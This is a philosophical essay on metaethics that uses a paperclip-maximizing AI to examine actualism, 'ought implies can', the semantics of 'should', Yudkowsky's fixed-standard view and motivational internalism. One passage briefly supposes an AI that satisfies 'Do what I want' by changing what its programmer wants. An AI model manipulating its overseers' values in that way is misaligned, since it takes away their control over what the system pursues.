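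The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximizer that a hospital invites to manage its supplies. Suppose it could do the job better than anyone, but would in fact turn the scalpels into paperclips. Actualists would tell it to decline, though they would tell it to accept if it cared about patients.

But actualism doesn't excuse the machine in the original choice between saving five patients (A) and making a million paperclips (B). Actualists ask what *would* happen if the machine chose A, and the fact that it won't choose A doesn't affect the answer. The patients would live, and nothing the machine did afterwards would undo that. The machine's values change the verdict only when the result of one act depends on what else it does.

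### Trouble for both sides

Possibilism can require an act that leads to the worst outcome. If the professor accepts, as possibilists say he should, the student gets nothing. We can make this outcome as bad as we like. Suppose the student would commit suicide after failing to get an offer, so that the outcome's value is −1,000 instead of 0. Possibilists must still say the professor should accept, since he could accept and write.

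They usually reply by distinguishing his unconditional obligation to accept and write from his conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. But a friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agrees that this may be the best advice to give but denies that it is true. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

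This seems a good account of the child's case, but it is less helpful to a professor who knows his own habits and is deciding what to do. He isn't trying to manipulate anybody, and he needs to know which of his two obligations to act on.

The same problem arises when the standard is the agent's own interests. Christopher Woodard describes a woman with a mild fear of flying who would not board a plane if she bought a ticket. Her best option is to buy a ticket and board, her second best is to buy nothing, and her worst is to buy a ticket and not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that her future refusal to board is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman, another possibilist, answers that she controls whether she boards, and that control is what matters in both prudence and morality. So using "should" to give advice also requires choosing between actualism and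 possibilism.

The main complaint about actualism is that it excuses people from duties because they are bad. It implies that the professor has no duty to help the student because he wouldn't do the work, and this would be so even if the only obstacle were his own intention not to do it. In a much worse case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody on either day. If each death is worth −1, killing today leads to −1 and refraining today leads to −10, so actualists have to say that he should kill today. Franz, in the earlier example, would at least have been preventing murders by other people, but this murderer would only be preventing his own.

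Jackson and Pargetter try to soften this by saying that what someone should do depends on which set of options we are asking about. The professor should accept and write if we are asking about his options over the whole period, but he should decline if we are asking about his options right now. He can't do both, but in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces, they argue that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted, so if he did accept and write, he would have had no obligation to decline. Their view means denying that someone who ought to accept and write ought to accept. One might also object that it doesn't tell him which obligation to act on.

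Possibilism also has trouble with agents who have bad characters. Apathetic Andy can give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he will give only if he reads Singer. Either activity can be part of a best possible series of acts, so possibilism permits him to play, even though he will then spend the money on more video games. Actualism requires him to read Singer because he will then give.

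Some philosophers take a middle view, securitism, on which an agent's future failings count only if the agent can't prevent them now. They were partly responding to another of Smith's cases. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally, which will disrupt traffic less if she accelerates. Should she accelerate because she is going to change lanes? It would be better to stay in her lane and not accelerate, and she controls at that moment both whether she accelerates and whether she changes lanes. Her intention to change lanes therefore seems a poor reason to excuse her from staying in her lane.

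Under securitism, the professor should accept if some resolution he could make today would get the comments written, and decline if he would abandon any resolution he made. This avoids both the pointless disaster and the easiest excuses. But it would still release an agent from an obligation if its bad motives were too stable for any present resolution to overcome, as a paperclip maximizer's presumably are.

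### Can an agent that cannot care do otherwise?

The professor can write the comments, but a paperclip maximizer may be unable to choose A, because it has no concern for patients and perhaps nothing could give it any. Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a moral duty to do what they can't do. If the machine can't choose A, this principle implies that it has no duty to do so.

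A jammed control would clearly excuse the machine. Being unable to care is different, because the theory requires the machine to choose A, not to care about the patients. We could get it to choose A by offering it two million paperclips. The theorist who cares about nobody could likewise choose A to get a promotion.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, considers a similar question about people. He argues that even if human selfishness stops us from mustering the will to do what justice demands, it doesn't follow that we are unable to do it. Wiens (2016), in *Rejoinder to Estlund*, discusses the test of inability that Estlund attributes to his opponents, which is whether the agent would fail despite trying. By that test the machine is able to choose A even though it never tries, because it would succeed if it did.

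Others are less sure that "won't" and "can't" are so easy to separate. Brennan (2014), in *Ought and Can; Can’t vs Won’t*, agrees that being unwilling to do something is normally no excuse. But some people act from compulsions they can't control, and he suspects that many of us are similarly unable to be *willing* to do certain things that morality might otherwise require.

Wiens argues in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* that weak motivation can limit what justice demands of people who make a good-faith effort to overcome it. This fits compulsive hand-washers who try hard to stop and fail. The paperclip maximizer makes no such effort, so the argument doesn't excuse it. Wiens also makes the stronger claim that justice can demand only what people are sufficiently likely to be motivated to do. If we extended that claim to all moral demands and all agents, the maximizer would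 have no duty to choose A.

The extension is hard to accept. The less an agent cared about others, the less it could be morally required to do, which is close to the complaint about actualism. If being unable to want something made us unable to do it, a devoted doctor would also be unable to choose B, even with the button for B under her finger.

Estlund considers another principle, "ought implies can will", on which an agent has no duty to do something if it can't muster the will, even if it is able to do it. If this principle is true and covers machines, it removes the paperclip maximizer's duty. The outcome of A still ranks above the outcome of B, because the ranking doesn't depend on what the machine can bring itself to do. A nurse who could save the five patients by cutting the machine's power should still do so.

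## Whose standard does "should" refer to?

The nurse who cuts the machine's power ranks outcomes by welfare and acts on that ranking, while the machine acts on a ranking by paperclips. Each could say "this is what I should do", but the word "should" doesn't specify either ranking. Philosophers disagree about what else supplies the standard.

Many linguists who study words like "should" start from an analysis that Angelika Kratzer developed between 1977 and 1991, mainly for "must" and "can". It separates what the word contributes to a sentence from what the context has to add.

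### The best open possibilities

On Kratzer's analysis, context adds two things. One is a set of open possibilities, meaning the ways things could go given the facts we are holding fixed. The other is a list of requirements for comparing them, which serves as the standard. To find out whether "should p" is true, we then take three steps:

1. Collect the open possibilities.
2. Compare them. Possibility v beats possibility w if v meets every requirement on the list that w meets, and at least one more.
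3. Discard every possibility that another one beats. "Should p" is true if p holds in all the possibilities that are left.

Kratzer's full definition also covers cases where no possibility is best, such as when an agent can always make one more paperclip. Linguists usually add something to make "should" weaker than "must", but the difference doesn't matter here.

The same recipe works for different kinds of sentences. In "The train should be here by now", the list describes how trains normally run. In "Members should keep their voices down", the list contains the club's rules. In "You should take the night train", it contains what the traveller wants.

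Suppose the machine can either save five patients (A) or make a million paperclips (B). Each option has one open possibility. A welfare standard might list the requirements "at least one patient lives", "at least two patients live" and so on up to five. The A possibility meets all five and the B possibility meets none. Only the A possibility is left after step 3, so "The machine should choose A" is true. A paperclip standard lists "the machine makes at least one paperclip", "at least two" and so on. The B possibility meets a million of these and the A possibility meets none, so "The machine should choose B" is true.

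If the list concerns only goats in Texas, neither possibility ranks above the other. Then "The machine should choose A" and "The machine should choose B" are both false, but "The machine should choose A or B" is true. This matches the consequentialist rule, under which both acts are permissible.

Merging the welfare list with the paperclip list doesn't avoid the need to pick a standard. On the merged list, A meets five requirements that B fails, and B meets a million that A fails. Neither possibility meets every requirement the other does, so both are left, and again it is false that the machine should choose A. Counting requirements would favour the paperclips, but step 2 doesn't involve counting. Anyone who cares about both welfare and paperclips has to set a new standard by saying how many paperclips a life is worth.

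What an agent should do also depends on which possibilities we count as open. Professor Procrastinate could accept a student's paper and write the comments, but he won't write them if he accepts. If we count "he accepts and writes" as open, it is the best possibility, and he should accept. If we hold his bad habits fixed, the only open possibilities are that he declines and that he accepts without writing, so he should decline. Kratzer's analysis allows both readings, so possibilists and actualists can both use it to state their dispute, but it doesn't settle who is right.

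The word "should" doesn't specify whose standard applies. In "Given what it wants, the machine should choose B", the opening words identify the standard as the machine's own. "Morally" is less informative because it calls for a moral standard without specifying whether that standard belongs to the machine, the speaker or nobody in particular.

### The agent, the speaker or an end

On one reading, a moral sentence uses the standard of the agent it is about. "The machine should choose A" is then false, whoever says it, because the machine's standard ranks B higher. Gilbert Harman's agent relativism ties some moral judgments to the agent's own motives in roughly this way. This reading is natural for advice, since we take back our advice to catch a train when we learn that the traveller isn't going home. But it makes moral criticism oddly easy to escape, because we would also have to take back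 "You shouldn't murder" when we learned that the murderer had no objection to murder.

James Dreier, one of the defenders of relative rankings, proposed in 1990 that the standard belongs to the speaker. On his view, called speaker relativism, moral words work somewhat like "I", which has one meaning but refers to a different person depending on who says it. "X is right" means roughly that x is right by the moral system that the speaker's own motives select. The doctor can therefore say truly that the machine should choose A, no matter how much the machine values paperclips. The view also explains why people who say they should do something are usually moved to do it, since their motives help determine what they are saying.

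The machine could say just as truly that it should choose B. It then seems not to contradict the doctor, in the same way that two people don't contradict each other when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

Speaker relativism also has difficulty with reports of what others think. When the doctor says "The machine thinks it should choose B", she doesn't mean that the machine thinks B is best by *her* standard. But she would mean that if "should" worked like "I", which refers to the speaker even in a report, so that I have to change Hans's "I" to "he" when I report what he thinks about himself. A speaker relativist can answer that some context-dependent words are more flexible than "I". "Everyone went to a local bar" may describe people who live in different cities and went to different bars. If "should" resembles "local", it can refer to the standard of whoever's thoughts we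 are reporting.

Stephen Finlay argues, most fully in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), that the standard depends on an end, which the speaker may state or leave implicit. Very roughly, "someone should do x in order that e happen" means that, if e happens, they are more likely to have done x than any alternative. The machine certainly chose A if the five patients live, because B never saves them, and it certainly chose B if it makes a million paperclips.

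The account needs some care when the agent is biased. Suppose A saves the patients with probability 0.9 and B saves them with probability 0.1. If we treat the two choices as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the machine chose A, given that the patients live, is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

But we know the machine, and might give A only a 1% chance of being chosen. The calculation then becomes:

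(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

Given that the patients live, it is now more likely that the machine chose B and they were lucky. But it would be absurd to conclude that the machine should choose B to save them. The probabilities therefore have to leave out what we know about the agent's inclinations and reflect only what each option tends to bring about.

People rarely add "in order that fewer people die" when they condemn a murder. According to Finlay, we leave the end unstated when we take it for granted, but we can also do so to put pressure on a listener who doesn't share it. If we flatly tell a selfish person that they should help, we imply that they are expected to share the end. This works on people who care what others expect of them, which a paperclip maximizer presumably doesn't.

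A simpler proposal is that moral "should" always refers to one fixed standard, no matter who is speaking or acting. The four proposals differ over what the doctor and the machine would be saying if both used "should" morally:

| Source of the standard | Doctor: "The machine should choose A" | Machine: "The machine should choose B" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | False | True |
| The speaker | True | True |
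| The end each speaker has in mind | True | True |
| One fixed welfare standard | True | False |

The last entry assumes that "should" means the same thing when the machine uses it as when the doctor does. The best-known defender of a fixed standard for the paperclip maximizer's case denies this.

### A function with one argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sets out his view in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He starts with the idea that if we should bring about an effect, we should also do what causes it. For example, a train is heading for a child tied to the tracks, and flipping a switch would stop it. If we should flip the switch, then we should also pull a string that flips it, and press a button that pulls the string.

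A simple machine for saving children could work in the same way. It would put one label on the situations its actions can reach. It would then work back from situations in which the child lives, putting a second label on the situations that lead to them. If a situation has both labels, the machine has a plan. The programmer could call the second label anything, since it means only "leads to the child living".

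Yudkowsky thinks that our word "right" stands for a similar but far more complicated computation. It covers whether anyone was killed, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether there has been justice, and much else. It also covers the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Nobody can write it all down, though everyone uses it every day.

Yudkowsky thinks rightness is still real. Suppose the way a group of objects looked to us depended on the remainder when their number is divided by five, so that a group of 17 looked the same as a group of two. 17 leaves a remainder of 2, and anyone who said 3 would be wrong, even though the remainder isn't a physical property like electric charge. Moral judgments can likewise be true or false without moral particles for them to describe.

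He then distinguishes two kinds of function. We can treat "sexy" as a function of two things, a person with tastes and someone they are looking at, so that the answer depends on whose tastes we put in. Or we can fix one person's tastes and treat it as a function of one thing, the person being looked at. The two corresponding readings of "right" are:

- **Two-place:** Right(agent, act), which looks up the agent's values and uses them to assess the act.
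- **One-place:** Right(act), which assesses every act by the same values.

Yudkowsky argues that morality is a one-place function. Suppose someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If morality were a two-place function that took his values as an input, killing would become right for him. On the one-place reading, the pill doesn't change what is right, because that still depends on whether anyone gets killed and whether people are happy. He might kill people after taking the pill, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

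The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing the view as the claim that "I should X" means I would attempt X if I were fully informed. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that this was not what he meant. A man who has taken the pill might know every relevant fact and still attempt to kill, so Ord's formula would imply that he should. Yudkowsky's own explanation starts from an imagined AI whose principle is "Do what I want". This AI could apparently satisfy its principle by changing what its programmer wants. That would not work for an AI that aimed at what the programmer's values *now* pick out.

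A one-place function in this sense need not be agent-neutral. The act it assesses can include facts about who is acting, such as that Kimbo is the girl's father. Even "everyone should do whatever they most want" could be a fixed standard, and under it the machine should make paperclips. On the one-place reading, the standard itself doesn't change when the agent's values do. Concluding that "the machine should choose A" also requires a claim about the content of the standard, which Yudkowsky supplies with his list of lives, happiness, freedom and justice.

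Yudkowsky doesn't expect moral argument to persuade a paperclip maximizer. He thinks no argument could persuade every possible mind, because minds could differ too much. Humans are alike enough for moral argument to be worthwhile. Three people dividing a pie, for example, will all at least think of equal shares. If one of them is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, the others can still say that fairness means a third each, even though he isn't persuaded. The paperclip maximizer is even less like us than the psychopath is. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about intelligence without human values in his parable of aliens who care only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps.

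### Where does the function come from?

Yudkowsky admits that nobody will find the function written on a star. He and other humans compute it, so it can look as though he has let the speaker's values back in. In a 2011 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Chappell tried to explain how these claims fit together. On his reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z". The speaker's desires are not part of that meaning, but they explain why the word has it. If Chappell had the values of a serial killer and said "Murder is right", his sentence would be true, but he would be speaking a slightly different language.

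On this reading, Yudkowsky's view is closer to Dreier's than it first appears. Both imply that the doctor speaks truly when she tells the machine to choose A, and that a speaker with very different values could also speak truly in saying "B is right". Dreier would say that "right" is one word that refers to different standards, as "I" refers to different people, while Yudkowsky would say that the speakers are using two words that sound alike. On both views, I can't make murder right by changing my own desires, because I am still using "right" with its present meaning when I describe that situation. Another commenter argued that if aliens altered everybody's preferences, this wouldn't change what we should do, just as altering how many eyes we have wouldn't change the number two.

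Chappell objected that this view seems to make it too easy to know that one's values are right. If my deepest values determine what "right" means, I can know without any investigation that they are right, yet we normally think that a person's fundamental values could be mistaken. A defender replied that we can misjudge what our deepest values are. But Chappell was concerned with a different error, in which we know exactly what we value most and are wrong to value it, and the reply doesn't allow for that.

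Another commenter worried that there might be nothing for "right" to mean. Yudkowsky counts the arguments that would move us as part of the function. If different arguments, or the same arguments in a different order, would move us to incompatible conclusions, "should" would refer to no single standard. Yet it seems the word would still mean something and we could still ask what to do. Yudkowsky claims only that our present values approximate an ideal morality to whatever extent such an ideal is coherent.

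### What should a paperclip maximizer do?

In November 2009, commenters on *A Less Wrong singularity article* argued about this at length. Kaj Sotala had started the thread by proposing that LessWrong's members write a journal paper summarizing Yudkowsky's arguments about AI. The plan mentioned the doctoral thesis of Joshua Greene, who rejects moral realism, and someone doubted that Yudkowsky would want to cite Greene with approval.

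Yudkowsky agreed. He held that "should" sentences are true or false, and that paperclip maximizers could recognise the true ones. They would agree with us about what should happen, but they would care instead about what leads to more paperclips. They would even agree that their goal was pointless, and would care about that no more than we care whether paperclip production justifies our goals.

Another commenter asked whether it made sense to apply "should not kill babies" to Yudkowsky, to a species of baby-eating aliens from one of his stories, to sharks and to volcanoes. Someone else, who doubted that "should" has one common usage, asked the three nearest people about volcanoes. One thought it true that volcanoes shouldn't kill people, and the other two thought it neither true nor false. Three people are too few to prove anything, but their answers suggest a complication for a fixed standard.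 An eruption can rank badly by that standard, yet it is strange to say that the volcano should have done otherwise. A paperclip maximizer chooses between options, so "should" fits it more easily.

Several people objected that Yudkowsky had no word for good advice to a paperclip maximizer. He had claimed that "will" was enough, since the machine will maximize paperclips anyway. One critic imagined a machine, less intelligent than himself, that planned to colonise Mars first even though invading Earth first would yield more paperclips. "Will" describes the machine's plan, but we need another word for the plan that would yield more paperclips.

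Yudkowsky's answer was that there are several better plans to choose from. Call the machine Clippy, and suppose that it is slightly irrational. We can then distinguish:

- what Clippy actually does;
- what it would do if it reasoned as well as its limited resources allow;
- what it would do with the same information and unlimited capacity to reason;
- what would in fact produce the most paperclips.

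Of the last three, he preferred to call the second the *rational* thing for Clippy to do, rather than what it "should" do by its own standards. He used "would-want" for what an agent would want under improved conditions. He wrote that Clippy *should* give up paperclips and become a friendly AI, meaning one that works for human good. He added that nobody could argue it into doing so, so there was little point in discussing what it should do.

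One reply was that the same ambiguity arises with humans. A traveller has one best plan given what she knows and another given the actual timetable, and we use "should" for both. If the ambiguity is a reason to stop using "should" in advice to Clippy, it is equally a reason to stop using it in advice to her.

The alternatives to Yudkowsky's usage tied "should" to a particular individual or group. On one proposal, "ought" with an individual's name attached refers to what that individual would want under suitable conditions, and "ought" with a group's name attached refers to the overlap in what its members would want. When a speaker attaches no name, the relevant group is the speaker and the intended audience. The argument for this was that we use "ought" to persuade people by appealing to values they share with us, which often include more than the values all humans share. Another proposal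 had one "should" for humans and others for alien societies that have many values and sometimes fail to act on them, but none for a simple paperclip maximizer, which has nothing resembling a conscience.

These proposals don't change any prediction about what Clippy will do. Yudkowsky conceded that people could define a word that way, and that the dispute was partly about definitions. But he thought that if we say Clippy has its own "should", we may start to imagine that it has its own view about morality, and that we might talk it out of that view. He compared this to a community that used "true" to mean "written in a certain book". We would translate their word as "written in that book" rather than conclude that truth varies between communities.

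### Is the standard private?

Critics complained that nobody else used "should" this way. One of them, Tim Tyler, thought that moral words normally refer to whatever moral framework is under discussion, and asked about the "oughts" of aliens. Yudkowsky answered that there are none. Aliens have desires, he said, but they don't choose by the criterion we call morality. Some readers suggested translating his "should" as "human should", and one thought even this was too broad and "Eliezer-would-want" would be more accurate.

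Stuart Armstrong asked whether the standard was objective, subjective but shared, or one person's subjective standard. Yudkowsky rejected the question in the thread on the proposed singularity article, comparing it to opening a suitcase that contains a million dollars and complaining that they aren't *objective* dollars. He argued that the adjective adds nothing unless we can describe what the universe would look like if the dollars were objective. One might reply that the question matters because the three answers have different implications if two humans have different fundamental values. If the standard is a single person's, for example, at least one of the two is talking about something else.

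A commenter called Alicorn pressed this point. She disagreed with Yudkowsky about what "should" means even though she wasn't an alien, and she asked whether he was declaring himself impossible to disagree with. He replied that he presumed, by default and as a courtesy, that other humans were discussing the same question as he was, because human motives are similar and might become more so with knowledge and reflection. He made no such presumption about a paperclip maximizer. Arguing with one would be like arguing with natural selection, which "sentenced" us to die of old age but has no opinion about whether ageing is good.

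Alicorn wasn't satisfied. She thinks we should pull a child off the train tracks because the child is a person with a claim to our protection, not because doing so leads to the best outcome. She and a consequentialist reach the same verdict by different methods, while the baby-eating aliens reach a different verdict by a third method. If what matters is the kind of question each asks, it isn't obvious that she is closer to the consequentialist than to the aliens. Yudkowsky replied that the difference between his reasons and hers was superficial compared with what actually produces the answer.

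How far the presumption holds is partly an empirical question. Tyler remarked that there is a human morality in about the same sense that there is a human height. Yudkowsky called this a wonderful epigram, though possibly too optimistic, and attributed to Greene the more pessimistic view that there is a human morality only in the sense that there is a human language. Heights vary around an average, whereas languages share some general features but a sentence in one may be meaningless in another. If Greene is right, there are many standards even among humans, not one fixed standard.

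### The missionary and the cannibals

R. M. Hare described the underlying problem in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a phrase book that gives him their word for "good", which happens to sound like the English one. They use it, as he does, to commend people and things. But he applies it to meek and gentle people, while they apply it to people who are bold and kill many enemies.

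In Hare's view, a missionary who says "Meek people are good" and cannibals who say "Meek people aren't good" disagree about whom to admire and imitate. Both sides use their word for "good" to commend. If the word simply meant "has the qualities that speakers of this language apply it to", both statements could be true, and the argument would end once a translator explained the two meanings.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a similar objection in the early 1990s to philosophers such as Richard Boyd, who held that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of it, much as "water" refers to the stuff people were in contact with when they learned the word. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Its inhabitants mean XYZ when they say "water", so if we say that water is H₂O and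 they say that it isn't, we aren't disagreeing.

On *Moral* Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act, to raise their children and to criticise one another. Suppose our use of the words tracks a property that a consequentialist theory describes, while theirs tracks one that a non-consequentialist theory describes. We say Franz should commit one murder to prevent two, and they say he shouldn't. On Boyd's account, the two groups mean different things and both may be right. But to Horgan and Timmons, and to many of their readers, the two groups seem to disagree about what Franz should do.

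The case is equally awkward for Yudkowsky. He says "right" refers to what the speaker's own moral psychology computes, so people with a sufficiently different psychology must be talking about something else when they use the word. He accepts this conclusion, and wrote in the 2011 discussion that people who use "should" for different facts create an illusion of disagreement.

Psy-Kosh, a commenter who defended the same view, tried to show how fully two opposed sides could agree. He imagined humans and paperclip maximizers scanning each other's minds to learn what the other side means by "better". Both sides then accept that turning the solar system into paperclips is better in the machines' sense and worse in the human sense. Neither side has a false belief, but each still tries to stop the other.

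If that is right, we can explain why the two sides *seem* to disagree. They can't both get what they want, and people who are about to fight usually do disagree about something. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell (2013) offer another explanation, that speakers sometimes argue about how to use a word by using it. Two sports fans who dispute whether a racehorse is an athlete may know all the facts about the horse. They are arguing about what the word "athlete" should cover, which can matter if, for instance, somebody is awarding a prize. The missionary and the cannibals might similarly be arguing about which standard is to govern a word that has so much influence on conduct.

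Janice Dowell (2016) questions whether our reaction to Moral Twin Earth is good evidence. Competent speakers know a lot about how to use their own words, but the case requires them to judge whether their word means the same as a word in an invented language that nobody has spoken. It isn't clear why competence in English should help with that.

The impression of disagreement is also much stronger in some cases than in others. The cannibals commend people, blame them and teach their children, so it is natural to translate their word as "good". A bare paperclip maximizer may do none of this and just choose whichever option it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It might have no word we would want to translate as "should". Yudkowsky's claim that aliens are discussing another subject is therefore more convincing for this machine than for aliens with a moral life.

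Another case from LessWrong falls in between. An imaginary winged species considers it wrong for a mother to keep raising her son once he is ready to fly, so she has someone else foster him. In most other respects its morality is like ours, and it doesn't apply the rule to humans, whose children can't fly. A theory on which "should" picks out one exact function seems to imply that its members have a view of a slightly different subject, rather than a different view of morality. It would be more natural to say that they share our subject and differ from us about mothers.

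### Disagreeing about what to do

Expressivists explain the disagreement without giving the two sides a common standard. They hold that a moral sentence mainly expresses an attitude or a plan, rather than describing how an act scores. C. L. Stevenson observed that people can disagree in attitude even when they agree about the facts, as when one member of a couple wants to go out for dinner and the other wants to stay in. In Allan Gibbard's later version, to judge that the machine should choose A is, roughly, to plan to choose A if one were ever in the machine's situation. The doctor can make this plan even for the imaginary case in which she loves paperclips.

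This lets her judgment apply as widely as Yudkowsky wanted. She needn't change it when she learns what the machine values or imagines taking the pill. On this account, the missionary and the cannibals disagree because their plans conflict, even if they apply "good" to different qualities.

Expressivists still have to explain sentences in which nobody expresses the plan. Somebody can say "If the machine should choose A, the nurse should cut its power" while having no view about what the machine should do. Kratzer's semantics handles this easily, because it gives the "if" clause a truth value relative to any standard we supply. Expressivists can use the same formalism. Gibbard evaluates sentences relative to both a way the world might be and a system of norms, and treats a speaker who sincerely asserts "The machine should choose A" as ruling out the combinations that make the sentence false.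 Critics doubt that the formalism explains what it is to rule out such a combination, as opposed to just believing something.

Conflicting aims aren't enough for disagreement, either. Two chess players both want to win, and only one can, but they needn't disagree about anything. An expressivist who says that the doctor disagrees with the paperclip maximizer has to explain why they are more like the missionary and the cannibals than like the chess players. If the maximizer only has preferences, and forms no plan for what anyone in its place is to do, the chess comparison seems better.

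### A rival "should"

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) considers communities whose most important practical words play the same role as ours but refer to different acts. Suppose that "should" refers to what ranks best by welfare, and that a society of paperclip-makers has a word, *should\**, that refers to what ranks best by paperclips. Its members deliberate with *should\** exactly as we deliberate with "should", and act on their conclusions. Eklund asks what, if anything, makes our word the better one to live by, a question that remains even if we can settle what everyone's words refer to.

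We might answer that everyone should use "should", which is true if using it leads to more welfare. But the paperclip-makers can answer that everyone *should\** use *should\**, which is equally true if using it leads to more paperclips. Asking which word we *really* should use, or have most reason to use, doesn't help, because their language may contain a rival for each of those expressions too. It is hard even to state the question without using one side's concepts.

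Yudkowsky would probably say that there is no further question. In *The Meaning of Right* he recalls wanting to discover an external morality and being ready to obey it. He came to think he would have no moral reason to obey it if it commanded him to kill babies. We have to use some standard to judge which standard is better, and he sees nothing wrong with using our own. He admits that this is a kind of loop, but says we are in the same position when we use our current reasoning to examine how well we reason.

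Relativists can accept the symmetry even more easily, since they never claimed that one standard was privileged. The symmetry most troubles realists who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. They don't want to find that reality favours welfare only in the sense of a word we happen to have, while the paperclip-makers have a rival word that works just as well for them.

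Eklund considers whether such realists could say that a word's practical role determines what it refers to. Any word that people use to settle what to do, as we use "should", would then refer to what they should do, whatever acts they applied it to. The paperclip-makers' *should\** would mean the same as our "should", and their belief that they should make paperclips could be false. The cannibals and the people of Moral Twin Earth would be disagreeing with us after all. The realist would need to explain how a word's role in deliberation could make it refer to one set of acts when a whole society has always used it for another.

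This proposal would apply only to agents that have a word or concept with the right role. A society that argues about what it *should\** do could be mistaken about it, but a machine that only predicts and chooses would have no opinion on the matter that could be mistaken.

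## Can a theorist who is indifferent to human welfare use "should" correctly?

A bare paperclip maximizer may have no word that we would translate as "should", but the theorist from the opening example does. He accepts a moral theory that ranks outcomes by welfare, so he tells the doctor "You should choose A", the option that saves five patients. But he cares about nobody and would do nothing to save the patients himself. His sentence is true by the welfare standard, but that doesn't show whether he is reporting what a theory implies, reporting what other people call right, or making a moral judgment of his own.

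We can find out whether the theorist uses "should" correctly by asking what would make him take back a claim that uses the word. An examiner marking a paper on utilitarianism may write "The doctor should choose A" in the margin and mean only that utilitarianism implies it. She can write this even if she thinks utilitarianism is false, and she would take it back if she found a mistake in the derivation. Similarly, an atheist can say that Catholics should go to Mass on Sundays.

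R. M. Hare, who devised the example of the missionary and the cannibals, also described an "inverted commas" use of moral words, in which speakers refer to what others call right without calling it right themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a criminal who feels no remorse but fakes it in court, admitting to having done "wrong" because he thinks the judge will then go easier on him. If the theorist were using "should" this way, he would take back his claim on learning that most people had come to prefer the paperclips.

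In fact he would say that most people were mistaken. He would change his mind only if somebody convinced him that we shouldn't rank outcomes by welfare. So he seems to be making a moral judgment of his own, but many philosophers deny that he can be, because the judgment doesn't motivate him.

His indifference is easy to miss while he is talking about the doctor, since even kind people can judge that a stranger should do something without doing anything about it. But his theory applies to everyone, so when he faces the choice between A and B himself, he has to conclude "I should choose A", and this doesn't motivate him either.

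### Must a moral judgment move the person who makes it?

According to motivational internalism in its simplest form, nobody can judge that they should do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. The motive can lose to a stronger one, as when someone thinks they should give money to charity but buys a coat instead. Externalists deny that this connection is necessary. They think there could be amoralists, who make moral judgments and are not moved by them at all.

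The dispute matters partly because of an argument against treating moral judgments as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right is somewhat motivated to do it.
2. Beliefs alone don't motivate anybody. (Believing that an antibiotic cures an infection moves me to take it only if I want to be cured.)
3. So moral judgments are not beliefs.

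Smith's *The Refined Moral Problem* presents the same ideas as three claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgments express beliefs about matters of fact, they motivate, other things being equal, and motivation requires a desire as well as a belief. A genuine amoralist would refute the first premise of the argument and leave its conclusion unsupported.

Some of the accounts of "should" in the previous section depend on whether internalism or externalism is right. Allan Gibbard roughly holds that judging that one should choose A means planning to choose A. The theorist has no such plan, so on this view he hasn't made the judgment. On James Dreier's view, the speaker's motives select the moral system that "right" refers to, and the theorist has no suitable motives. But Eliezer Yudkowsky said that paperclip maximizers could agree with us about what should happen and not care. If he meant that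 they would be making moral judgments, his claim requires externalism.

### When someone changes their mind

Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by asking what happens when people change their moral opinions. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic. Thomson then convinces her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, provided she is a good and strong-willed person who isn't depressed or apathetic. Internalism explains why her motivation follows her judgment, since being motivated is part of making the judgment.

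An externalist has to add a desire that connects moral judgment to motivation. Smith thinks only a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, could do this. But he thinks good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love. Someone who cared about these only because they are right would have what he calls a moral fetish.

Externalists reply that a good person can want to do what is right and also love his sister for her own sake. David Copp suggests that a good person may be disposed to want whatever she judges right, without a further desire to do the right thing as such. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir keeps the desire to be moral but gives it a smaller role. It leads someone who judges that they should help a stranger to want to help, and this new desire can then persist on its own.

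These replies seem to answer the charge of fetishism. Smith's argument is also about good and strong-willed people, and the theorist isn't a good person in the relevant sense. If we persuaded him to rank outcomes by paperclips instead of welfare, his behavior would change only in what he said. An externalist would say that he had changed his moral opinion but lacked the desire that would make it matter to him. An internalist would have to say that he never had a moral opinion to change.

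### The amoralist and the colour-blind speaker

David Brink objected in 1989 that internalism makes the amoralist inconceivable, when we seem to have no trouble conceiving of one. The sceptic who asks "Why be moral?" apparently knows what morality requires and wants to know why he should care. Externalists also use everyday examples, including psychopaths and depressives (Bromwich 2013).

Svavarsdóttir gives a fuller case, in which Virginia appeals to moral considerations to ask Patrick to help victims of political oppression. Patrick agrees with her about morality but says he just doesn't care. He isn't pretending or weak-willed. One possible explanation is that he has made a moral judgment that doesn't motivate him. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists exclude this explanation before looking at the evidence, so it is up to them to show that it is impossible. They can answer that we should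 assess a theory by how well it explains moral thinking in general, and that one puzzling case isn't enough to refute it.

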